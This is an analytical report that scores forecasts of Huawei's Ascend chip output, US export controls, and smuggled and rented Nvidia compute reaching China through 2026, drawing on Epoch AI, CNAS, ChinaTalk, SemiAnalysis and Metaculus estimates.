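Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times Kessler's forecast and twice Huawei's target. But these counts may cover different chips, since Kessler didn't say whether he meant 910Bs or 910Cs. A 910C contains two logic dies (a die is a single piece of silicon) and has twice the arithmetic speed of a 910B.

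In its modeling, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 through 2025, which is 110,000 more chips than the total for 2025 alone. If the extra chips were all 910Bs from late 2024, Huawei made 190,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in 2025, or about 536,000 H100e. The forecasts can then be scored by compute as well.

| Forecast for 2025 | Chips | In H100e | Error factor by count | Error factor by compute |
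|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler's ceiling | At most 200,000 | 76,000 if all 910B, 152,000 if all 910C | At least 4 | At least 3.5 to 7 |
| Huawei's reported target | 400,000 | 152,000 to 304,000 | 2 | 1.8 to 3.5 |

The 800,000 figure is an estimate. If Epoch AI's usual margin of about 1.5-fold applies, the true number could be as low as 530,000, which would still be 2.7 times Kessler's ceiling. He gave that ceiling more than five months into the year, so his forecast was far too low even though less than seven months remained.

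### Whose chips were they?

Huawei exceeded the ceiling largely by using foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C showed logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei got the logic dies through a front. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a company called Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. The assumed mix of chips for 2025 contains about 1.4 million dies. Epoch AI assumes Huawei loses a fifth of its chips when it packages the dies with their memory, which raises the number needed to about 1.8 million, so TSMC's dies could have covered the whole year.

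The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies on top of one another. A chip's HBM sits right beside its logic dies, with thousands of tiny connections between them, so it can feed data to the logic far faster than ordinary memory can. The United States restricted HBM sales to China only from the turn of 2025. In the last months of 2024, Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks of 16 gigabytes (GB) each. A 910C needs 128 GB, or eight stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and, again, that a fifth of its chips failed in packaging:

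13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB

166 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB ≈ 1.04 million 910Cs

Production in late 2024 and 2025 used up nearly three quarters of that memory, leaving enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks the HBM smuggled in 2025 was enough for another 150,000. It calls this estimate highly speculative because it infers the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products.

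Kessler's ceiling was wrong as a forecast of how much AI compute Huawei would supply in 2025, but much more reasonable as an estimate of what Huawei could make once its foreign parts ran out. He was probably right about China's own capacity, since Chinese companies were making very little HBM even at the start of 2026, and few if any of the 800,000 chips can have been wholly Chinese. But he was also talking about chips that companies in China would receive, and a chip with Korean memory computes just as fast as one with Chinese memory. Huawei already held most of the foreign parts when he testified.

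The same distinction weakens the case for Huang's forecast. On a 2025 earnings call, according to KrASIA, he called the assumption that China could not make AI chips "clearly wrong". Yet Huawei's best chip that year contained Taiwanese logic and Korean memory. It was therefore weak evidence that China could build such a chip itself, though it was good evidence that Huawei could design one and evade the export controls.

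### More chips in 2026, and better evidence

The mix of chips in 2026 is a fairer test of the forecasts, because Huawei's foreign stockpiles are running out. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The last column of the table below is calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

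| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Those rows add up to 867,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. About 990,000 of the chips, or two thirds, would have Chinese memory, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to make far more of the logic for the 950 than it did for the 910C. Largely domestic production in 2026 could be almost five times the limit Kessler gave for 2025. SMIC is still likely to depend on foreign tools, but an industry with that output is not crippled. Huang's prediction that China would build its own chips looks much more accurate than it did a year ago.

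The total could still be lower. Huawei planned the 950DT for the last quarter of the year, and without any 950DTs it would have made 1.18 million chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand.

Huawei's chip count nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but its compute grows only about 1.6-fold. By rated speed the 950 counts for about 0.5 H100e and the older 910C for 0.76. Huawei made the newer chip's logic dies much smaller, about 400 square millimeters each instead of 665, probably because SMIC's process leaves more defects than TSMC's. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that work (the yield) drops exponentially with their size:

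yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimeter die would have a 12% yield. The formula gives 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's. These figures are illustrations, not SMIC's actual yields, but they show why Huawei would accept slower chips to get more that work.

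Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is 3.8% of that, and would be no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes the gap to both the number of chips and their speed. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the specified speed of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much compute.

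If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the gap would be nearly 200 to one. Epoch AI divides it into a difference in memory supply and a difference in how much arithmetic each company gets from a gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute, so most of the 2026 gap in compute comes from memory supply. SemiAnalysis's figures for logic support this. It calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, whereas Huawei's 1.5 million chips contain only about 3 million. Tom's Hardware cited a SemiAnalysis projection of more than 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 alone if SMIC gave Huawei half its output. Anyone who read this as a forecast of finished chips would have greatly overestimated Huawei's production.

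Huawei got around the HBM shortage with the 950PR, which uses slower memory with half the bandwidth of the 910C's. The chip is meant for the stage when a model reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip moves. Writing the answer depends more on memory bandwidth, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Half the chips in the 2026 total are therefore specialized, and the total overstates how useful they are for general AI work.

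### Training on Ascend

Software reduces Huawei's usable compute further. The 910C's rated speed is 76% of an H100's, but the CFR, a US think tank, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only about 60% as well as an H100. If that result is typical, the H100e figures overstate the 910C's contribution by about a quarter. Huawei's alternative to CUDA, called CANN, has a reputation for bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers to get their programs working.

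DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it never completed a training run, and it went back to Nvidia. Faults disrupt training more than they disrupt serving finished models, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks and a single fault can interrupt them all.

Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by wiring more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. By Blablová and Rahman's figures for 16-bit arithmetic, a CloudMatrix is rated at about 1.6 times the speed of a rack of Nvidia's B300s, but uses more than five times as many chips. Epoch AI considers these large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, although Huawei has not published enough measurements to show how well they perform.

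Other developers have had more success than DeepSeek. In January 2024 iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company, released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. It followed a year later with a reasoning model, Spark X1. Some accounts say that Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in 2026, entirely on Ascend chips. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is stronger evidence because it was trained on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Large training runs on Chinese hardware are evidently possible now, but Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

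### The Metaculus tournament

Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) is the closest thing to a systematic record of forecasts on the subject. The tournament opened in December 2023, added a second round in January 2024 and has 27 questions, all written by Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Forecasters also received a background paper, *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), which correctly identified SMIC's 7 nm process as China's best and lithography as a major obstacle. But the paper also said that Chinese designers had been shut off from foreign factories since October 2022, and within about a year Huawei had proved that wrong.

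Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* (2024) has been the easiest question. The order must be for more than 20,000 chips designed and fabricated in China, according to a copy of the question on a play-money market. The probability was 95% with 38 forecasters and later 99.9% with 49. The answer is almost certainly yes, given Meituan's 50,000 chips and Huawei's 950s, although the word "fabricated" could have ruled out 910Cs with dies made by TSMC.

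The forecasters did worse on foreign chips. Metaculus' question on large orders of US or allied chips (2024) resolved as yes. The probability had been 31% at one point and reached only 50% by the end. Metaculus gave the community a baseline score of −11.3. On that scale a constant forecast of 50% earns zero, and for an event that happens the formula is:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A score of −11.3 corresponds to a steady probability of about 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss. Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s in this period.

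Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), which is still open, asks whether a Chinese company will have trained a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027, if any Chinese company has trained a frontier model at all. The forecast rose from 54% to 71%, and then to 80% by November 2025, according to the list of related questions on a page by the Metaculus user HamishL (2025). LongCat-2.0 and perhaps GLM-5 were trained mainly on Chinese chips, but whether either counts as a frontier model depends on the definition, since the best Chinese models trail American ones by months.

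| Question | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large order of domestic chips | 95%, then 99.9% | Almost certainly yes | 0.003, then about 0 | 0.90, then about 1 |
| Large order of US or allied chips | 31%, then 50% | Yes | 0.48, then 0.25 | Does not apply |
| Frontier model trained mainly on Chinese chips | 54%, then 80% | Depends on "frontier" | 0.21, then 0.04 | 0.29, then 0.64 |
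| More than 150 million transistors per mm² by 2027 | 27% | Depends on the measure | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The question in the last row comes from a Metaculus list of those in the tournament. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, which would make the answer no. Huawei's own figures for its phone chips are 155 million in 2025 and, with partly stacked logic, 238 million in 2026, which could make the answer yes.

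The same list includes a question about US chip design software, another of the chokeholds in Allen's analysis. Forecasters expected China to provide 18.5% of the main suppliers' revenue in the last quarter of 2025. The result was 10.5%, an error factor of 0.57. Restrictions may have hurt sales more than forecasters expected, or Chinese designers may have switched to other software. The revenue figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

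### Most of the Chinese market, little of the world's compute

People who think the controls backfired usually cite market share. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that the company's share in China had fallen from about 95% to 50% (Quartz). Deng wrote in June 2026 that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were set to dominate the country's AI server market (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Huawei's Eric Xu has since said that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), though Huawei concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Some analysts expect domestic chips to reach 90% of the market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

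Supporters of the controls prefer to compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Chinese designers can hold most of their home market and still produce far less than Nvidia, because a company's market share rises when governments remove its main competitor, not only when it sells more. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. If that were already 90% of the Chinese market, the whole market would be only 1.2 million H100e, about 5% of Nvidia's output.

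By the time President Trump agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing had turned to promoting domestic chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. Supporters of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, can reasonably say that the US export controls helped to cause Beijing's decision, but the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency. China set up its main chip investment fund in 2014. According to CSIS, self-sufficiency went from an industrial goal to a top national security priority in 2018, and the government then committed more than $100 billion. Nobody can say how much of Huawei's growth would have happened without the 2022 controls.

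The backfire forecast was right about customers. Huawei now has more demand than it can meet, which no Chinese designer had in 2022. But the forecast depended on customers and revenue being enough for Chinese designers to catch up with Nvidia, and Huawei's main problem in 2026 is getting enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Allen's 2022 list of chokepoints did not include HBM, and the US allowed its sale to China for two more years. In that time, Chinese companies bought enough for about a million of Huawei's chips.

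## Did forecasters foresee smuggled and rented chips?

Analysts warned in 2023 that chip smuggling into China would grow, but the most detailed forecast was 40 to 50 times too low for 2025. The forecasters knew that Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries, but left rental out of their numbers. By the end of 2025, rental was probably giving Chinese developers more computing power than smuggling was.

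### What forecasters expected in 2023

Allen expected in October 2022 that Chinese organizations would invest heavily in evading the controls, but he didn't estimate how many chips they would get. By February 2023 analysts were discussing both smuggled and rented chips. Welch and Schneider (2023), in *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations*, talked with the researcher Lennart Heim and the historian Chris Miller about how feasible smuggling was and about export controls on cloud computing, which lets customers rent computers over the internet.

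The most detailed forecast came that October from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of restricted AI chips in 2023, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. They knew of only one earlier estimate, about 50 A100s a year. For 2025 they forecast 5,500 chips, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. They used a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical in ratios, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends:

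√(150 × 200,000) ≈ 5,500

The forecast assumed that groups linked to the Chinese state would attempt large-scale smuggling and that the United States would take no new measures against it. Grunewald and Aird said these assumptions made the figure higher than their unconditional best guess. They gave a 20% chance that more than 25,000 chips would be smuggled in 2025, which they thought could keep at least one Chinese AI laboratory supplied.

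They began by simulating two scenarios. If smugglers relied on many small orders, the median was 1,500 chips. If they relied on a few large buyers outside China, it was 14,000, with an interval of 900 to 210,000. The arithmetic of the larger scenario is simple when each input takes its central value:

2 buyers × 8,000 chips each × 80% sent on to China × 98% arriving ≈ 12,500 chips

Grunewald and Aird then settled on an overall figure well below the 14,000, partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling was harder than it looked, and this adjustment made their forecast less accurate.

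Three weeks later CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) summarized and extended the same research. It forecast that a serious smuggling effort would get thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China, with simulated totals ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. It also gave good reasons to expect smuggling to grow. Chinese demand would rise, the chips China could legally buy would fall further behind the best ones, and a growing world supply would offer more chances to divert chips.

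Grunewald and Aird guessed that smuggling of A100s and H100s would almost stop if Chinese customers could buy enough A800s and H800s. The US banned exports of both chips to China the same month, which shrank the legal supply.

### Estimates from known cases

In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025), Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved a median of about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 17,500 to 780,000. The median is 25 times what Grunewald and Aird had forecast for 2025.

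By then, six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a range, pick a random value from every range, calculate a total, and repeat this thousands of times. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 such draws for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e, with 90% of the results between 176,000 and 565,000.

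Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) combines two estimates of how much compute was smuggled through the end of 2025. One starts from chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain, and the other from chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. The median was 530,000 H100e for diversion and 700,000 for resale, and the combined estimate was 660,000 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million).

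For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It discounted them, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then allowed for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

total smuggled ≈ detected chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The share of smuggled chips that is detected is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 25%, a total of 530,000 H100e implies that about 130,000 H100e of detected chips reached China. The same detected amount would imply a total of 1.3 million H100e if the detection rate were 10%, or about 165,000 if it were 80%.

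The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The geometric means of those ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, give 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 144,000.

That is very close to CNAS's 140,000, but Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges from CNAS, and ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS estimate. All three rely on much of the same journalism, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

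### How much one case can matter

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in a case involving about $2.5 billion of servers. The case led ChinaTalk to raise its lower bound for 2025, which moved the median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100 equivalents, although the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of servers reached China. The Megaspeed case accounts for another 111,000. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips and denies smuggling any.

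*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes the uncertainty in the Megaspeed figure. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in a late 2025 audit, and Epoch AI counted the missing 50,000 as allegedly smuggled. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all the chips by visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's total for alleged smuggling falls by almost two fifths. Epoch AI's simulation already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed had smuggled nothing.

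However, Grunewald cites a newer allegation, reported in The Information, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than half the number of chips in Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025, though the estimate may already include some of these chips.

### Putting the estimates on one scale

The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which measures smuggling in electrical power. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 12, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for legal sale there.

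Converting gigawatts into chips requires an assumption about power per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* implies 1 kilowatt (kW). Grunewald says the servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in them, which suggests 1.25 kW per chip. The table uses 1.25 kW throughout.

| Source | Period | Chips (median) | H100e | Power |
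|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, forecast | 2025 | 5,500 | 5,500 if all H100s | 0.007 GW |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 | 0.18 GW |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 0.27 GW |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 0.35 GW |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 0.58 GW |
| Patel and colleagues | Probably through late 2026 | 1.2 million | 1.2 to 2.1 million | More than 1.5 GW |

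The conversion to H100e depends on which chips the smugglers carried. CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips converts to 103,000 H100e because about a third were older A100s. Epoch AI gets a higher total than ChinaTalk for 2025 largely because it assumes more of Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s. The low end of the SemiAnalysis range is for a stock of only H100s and H200s, and the high end is for the same mix as the Supermicro servers, about half of which held B200s.

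SemiAnalysis's figure is about two and a half times Epoch AI's, but it probably includes most of 2026. If Epoch AI's median through 2025 is right, reaching SemiAnalysis's figure would have required smugglers to move over 700,000 chips in less than 11 months of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025.

### Shipments that don't add up

SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number in known data centers outside China, rather than using a simulation. For years it has found more chips shipped than installed. The difference may overstate smuggling, because it would also include chips in warehouses or unreported data centers. The data are private, and SemiAnalysis sells access to them.

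Public trade records offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the servers China recorded importing from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 with the much smaller exports Malaysia recorded. The gap is $3.2 billion. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, that would buy roughly 100,000 chips, or a little over a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025.

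Such gaps can have innocent causes. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. China records where the goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

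Nanos and colleagues looked at prices and found that servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. They put the value of the suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. At $31,000 a chip, that is about 350,000 chips, or 0.44 GW. Adding this to Epoch AI's total through 2025 gives about 1 GW, which makes 1.5 GW plausible but doesn't confirm it. SemiAnalysis believes the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States, which these records may miss.

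### What Nvidia said

According to Grunewald, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. He was still saying so in May 2025. By then Singapore had charged three people with fraud in a case that involved $390 million of servers and that news reports linked to Nvidia chips. Nvidia later called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

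Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang changed his position on smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

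The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show whether the total is closer to 450,000 H100e or 2 million. "A drop in the bucket" could be a fair description of smuggling relative to Nvidia's own business. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute, but roughly a third of China's.

### Rented chips

Senators at the hearing were also worried about rented chips. In his opening statement, the chairman cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Until a new US rule in November 2026, this was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

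Grunewald and Aird foresaw that Chinese companies could train models on chips abroad. They gave the example of Alibaba setting up a data center in Indonesia and training models there on H100s, but excluded it because it wouldn't be smuggling. They noted that rental could reduce demand for smuggled chips. But they expected some customers to prefer owning, because rented chips cost more for the same work and a provider could cut off access overnight.

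Chinese companies rented chips on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's planned capacity for five to seven years. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s by ChinaTalk's estimate of roughly 2.5 H100s per B200. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s, each with roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100, have legally entered mainland China since Washington allowed those sales.

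ChinaTalk estimated total remote access at about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and called this the most uncertain part of its count. It listed the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, gave each a range of sizes, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered clusters. The largest uncertainty came from a ByteDance cluster that the US company Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia. None of the big American cloud companies would say how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

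*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) instead gives a range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower limit is the total of the rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, subtracting the compute that leading US laboratories use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million. Chinese customers would reach that limit only if they rented everything available, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

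Another rough check uses ChinaTalk's separate estimate that China needs 2.8 million H100e of compute. Subtracting the 1.8 million inside China leaves about 1 million to come from abroad, or about 800,000 using Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling. Both amounts are within ChinaTalk's range for remote access.

A chip can be both smuggled and rented. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings. Those chips would belong in an estimate of smuggling but not in one of remote access.

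### Can rented chips train large models?

ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use the foreign chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disagreed, arguing that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

The reader has the better argument on latency. Chips need to be close together during training because they constantly exchange results, but engineers in Hangzhou or Beijing can send the training data once, check progress remotely, and copy the finished model back. The Carnegie Endowment's report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train abroad also counts against ChinaTalk's view.

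For training a large model, the size of each cluster matters more than its distance from China. A million H100e spread over dozens of sites can't easily train one model together. But even Tencent's 15,000 B200s could do a large training run if they were in one place. At 30% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform 2 × 10^25 operations, the assumed training compute of Kimi K3, in about three weeks. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 104 days.

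Metaculus users gave a 24% probability that a Chinese frontier model would have been trained using US cloud compute, if any Chinese company had trained a frontier model before 2025. That forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.58 if the answer was yes and 0.06 if it was no. The reports of training in Southeast Asia don't settle the question, because they concern later models and a data center in Malaysia may not belong to a US cloud company. The best-documented Chinese model of 2024, DeepSeek-V3, was trained on H800s that Nvidia could legally sell to China. The 24% was therefore reasonable for that narrow question, but it was little guide to how much compute Chinese companies would come to rent.

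SemiAnalysis argued in November 2026 that renting chips to Chinese laboratories served American interests better than a ban would, because US companies earn the profits and the government can monitor the laboratories and cut them off almost instantly. Unlike smuggled chips, rented ones can become unavailable to China as soon as the rules change. For scoring forecasts, rented chips therefore belong in a count of what Chinese developers can use today, but not in a count of what China could keep using after a complete ban.

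### Which channel did they underrate?

Both central estimates of smuggling for 2025 are above Grunewald and Aird's 95% interval, which ends at 200,000 chips. ChinaTalk estimates 216,000 and Epoch AI estimates 280,000. Grunewald and Aird's distribution gave only about a 2% chance of results that high. The true number could still be inside their interval, since Epoch AI's 90% interval starts at 110,000. But the top of Grunewald and Aird's interval is more than 1,300 times the bottom, and an interval that wide should have contained the outcome comfortably.

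The forecast of a 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips looks like a clear miss (a Brier score of 0.64), because even the low ends of the later estimates are more than four times that number. CNAS's estimate of "thousands to tens of thousands" was also too low, although its simulated range of up to hundreds of thousands was wide enough. No later estimate contradicts the guess of hundreds of chips for 2023, and ChinaTalk assumes that large-scale smuggling began only in 2024.

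World chip production doesn't explain the error. Grunewald and Aird expected 200,000 chips to be about 4% of the restricted chips made in 2025, which implies total production of 5 million. Out of that total, their median forecast had smugglers getting about one chip in 900, while Epoch AI's estimate would be one in 18. Grunewald and Aird had assumed that two large buyers would each order about 8,000 chips a year, with 60,000 at the top of the range. The Supermicro case alone allegedly involved about 80,000 chips.

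Forecasters did better on where and when smuggling would happen. The ten countries they considered the most likely routes included Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all of which feature in later cases. They also predicted more smuggling whenever China's legal supply shrank. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips in about three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025.

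The 2023 forecasts didn't give a number for rental, so it has no error factor, but it was still the more serious omission. ChinaTalk's median for remote access is more than twice its median for smuggled chips, and one and a half times Epoch AI's. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling and rental together supply about 1.5 million H100e, or 52% of the compute that Chinese developers can use. Grunewald's November 2026 estimate of that share was almost half. Someone who had relied on the median smuggling forecast in 2023 and ignored rental would have missed nearly all the compute from these two sources.

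## Why did the forecasts miss where they missed?

Most of the large errors arose because governments kept changing the rules, controls took years to have their full effect, and US companies bought chips faster than almost anyone expected. Many forecasters also assumed that a country short of chips would have poor models.

### Rules that kept changing

The officials who wrote the October 2022 rule expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. According to CSIS, they assumed that designing a new chip to fall below one of the two thresholds would take Nvidia several years, as chip design usually does. They didn't know that Nvidia could modify chips it had already made. Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into each chip so it can switch off defective parts and still sell the chip. To make the A800, it blew fuses on A100s to slow their connections to other chips.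 The H800 needed only a minor redesign.

Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended, but it did not act until October 2023. Forecasters who expected China to lose access to good chips within a year understood what the government intended but overestimated how well the rule would work, so their forecasts of Chinese compute were too low.

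The delay also distorted forecasts of smuggling. CSIS cites a report that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s legally, so analysts who forecast smuggling in 2023 had only a few small cases to work from.

After the October 2023 revision, SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* called the new chip restrictions very strong and said they closed most of the loopholes. Nvidia then sold China about 1.5 million H20s, until Washington stopped those sales too in April 2025. Anyone who had projected H20 sales forward would have overestimated China's legal imports and probably underestimated smuggling and demand for Huawei's chips.

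### The H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

Early in 2026, Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire AI chips equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of this compute to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Ascends made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories had made for Chinese proxies. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 or H200, so the forecast comes to about 800,000 H100 equivalents, including roughly 480,000 H200s.

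US policy left room for that many. In January the Commerce Department began considering H200 exports case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit up to one million chips. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, the main conditions were that Nvidia could sell China no more than half the volume it sold to US customers and that the US government would collect 25% of the price.

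Few H200s reached mainland China. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August, Chinese companies were allowed up to 100,000 chips each but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Grunewald himself later estimated that only about 40,000 had legally entered the mainland.

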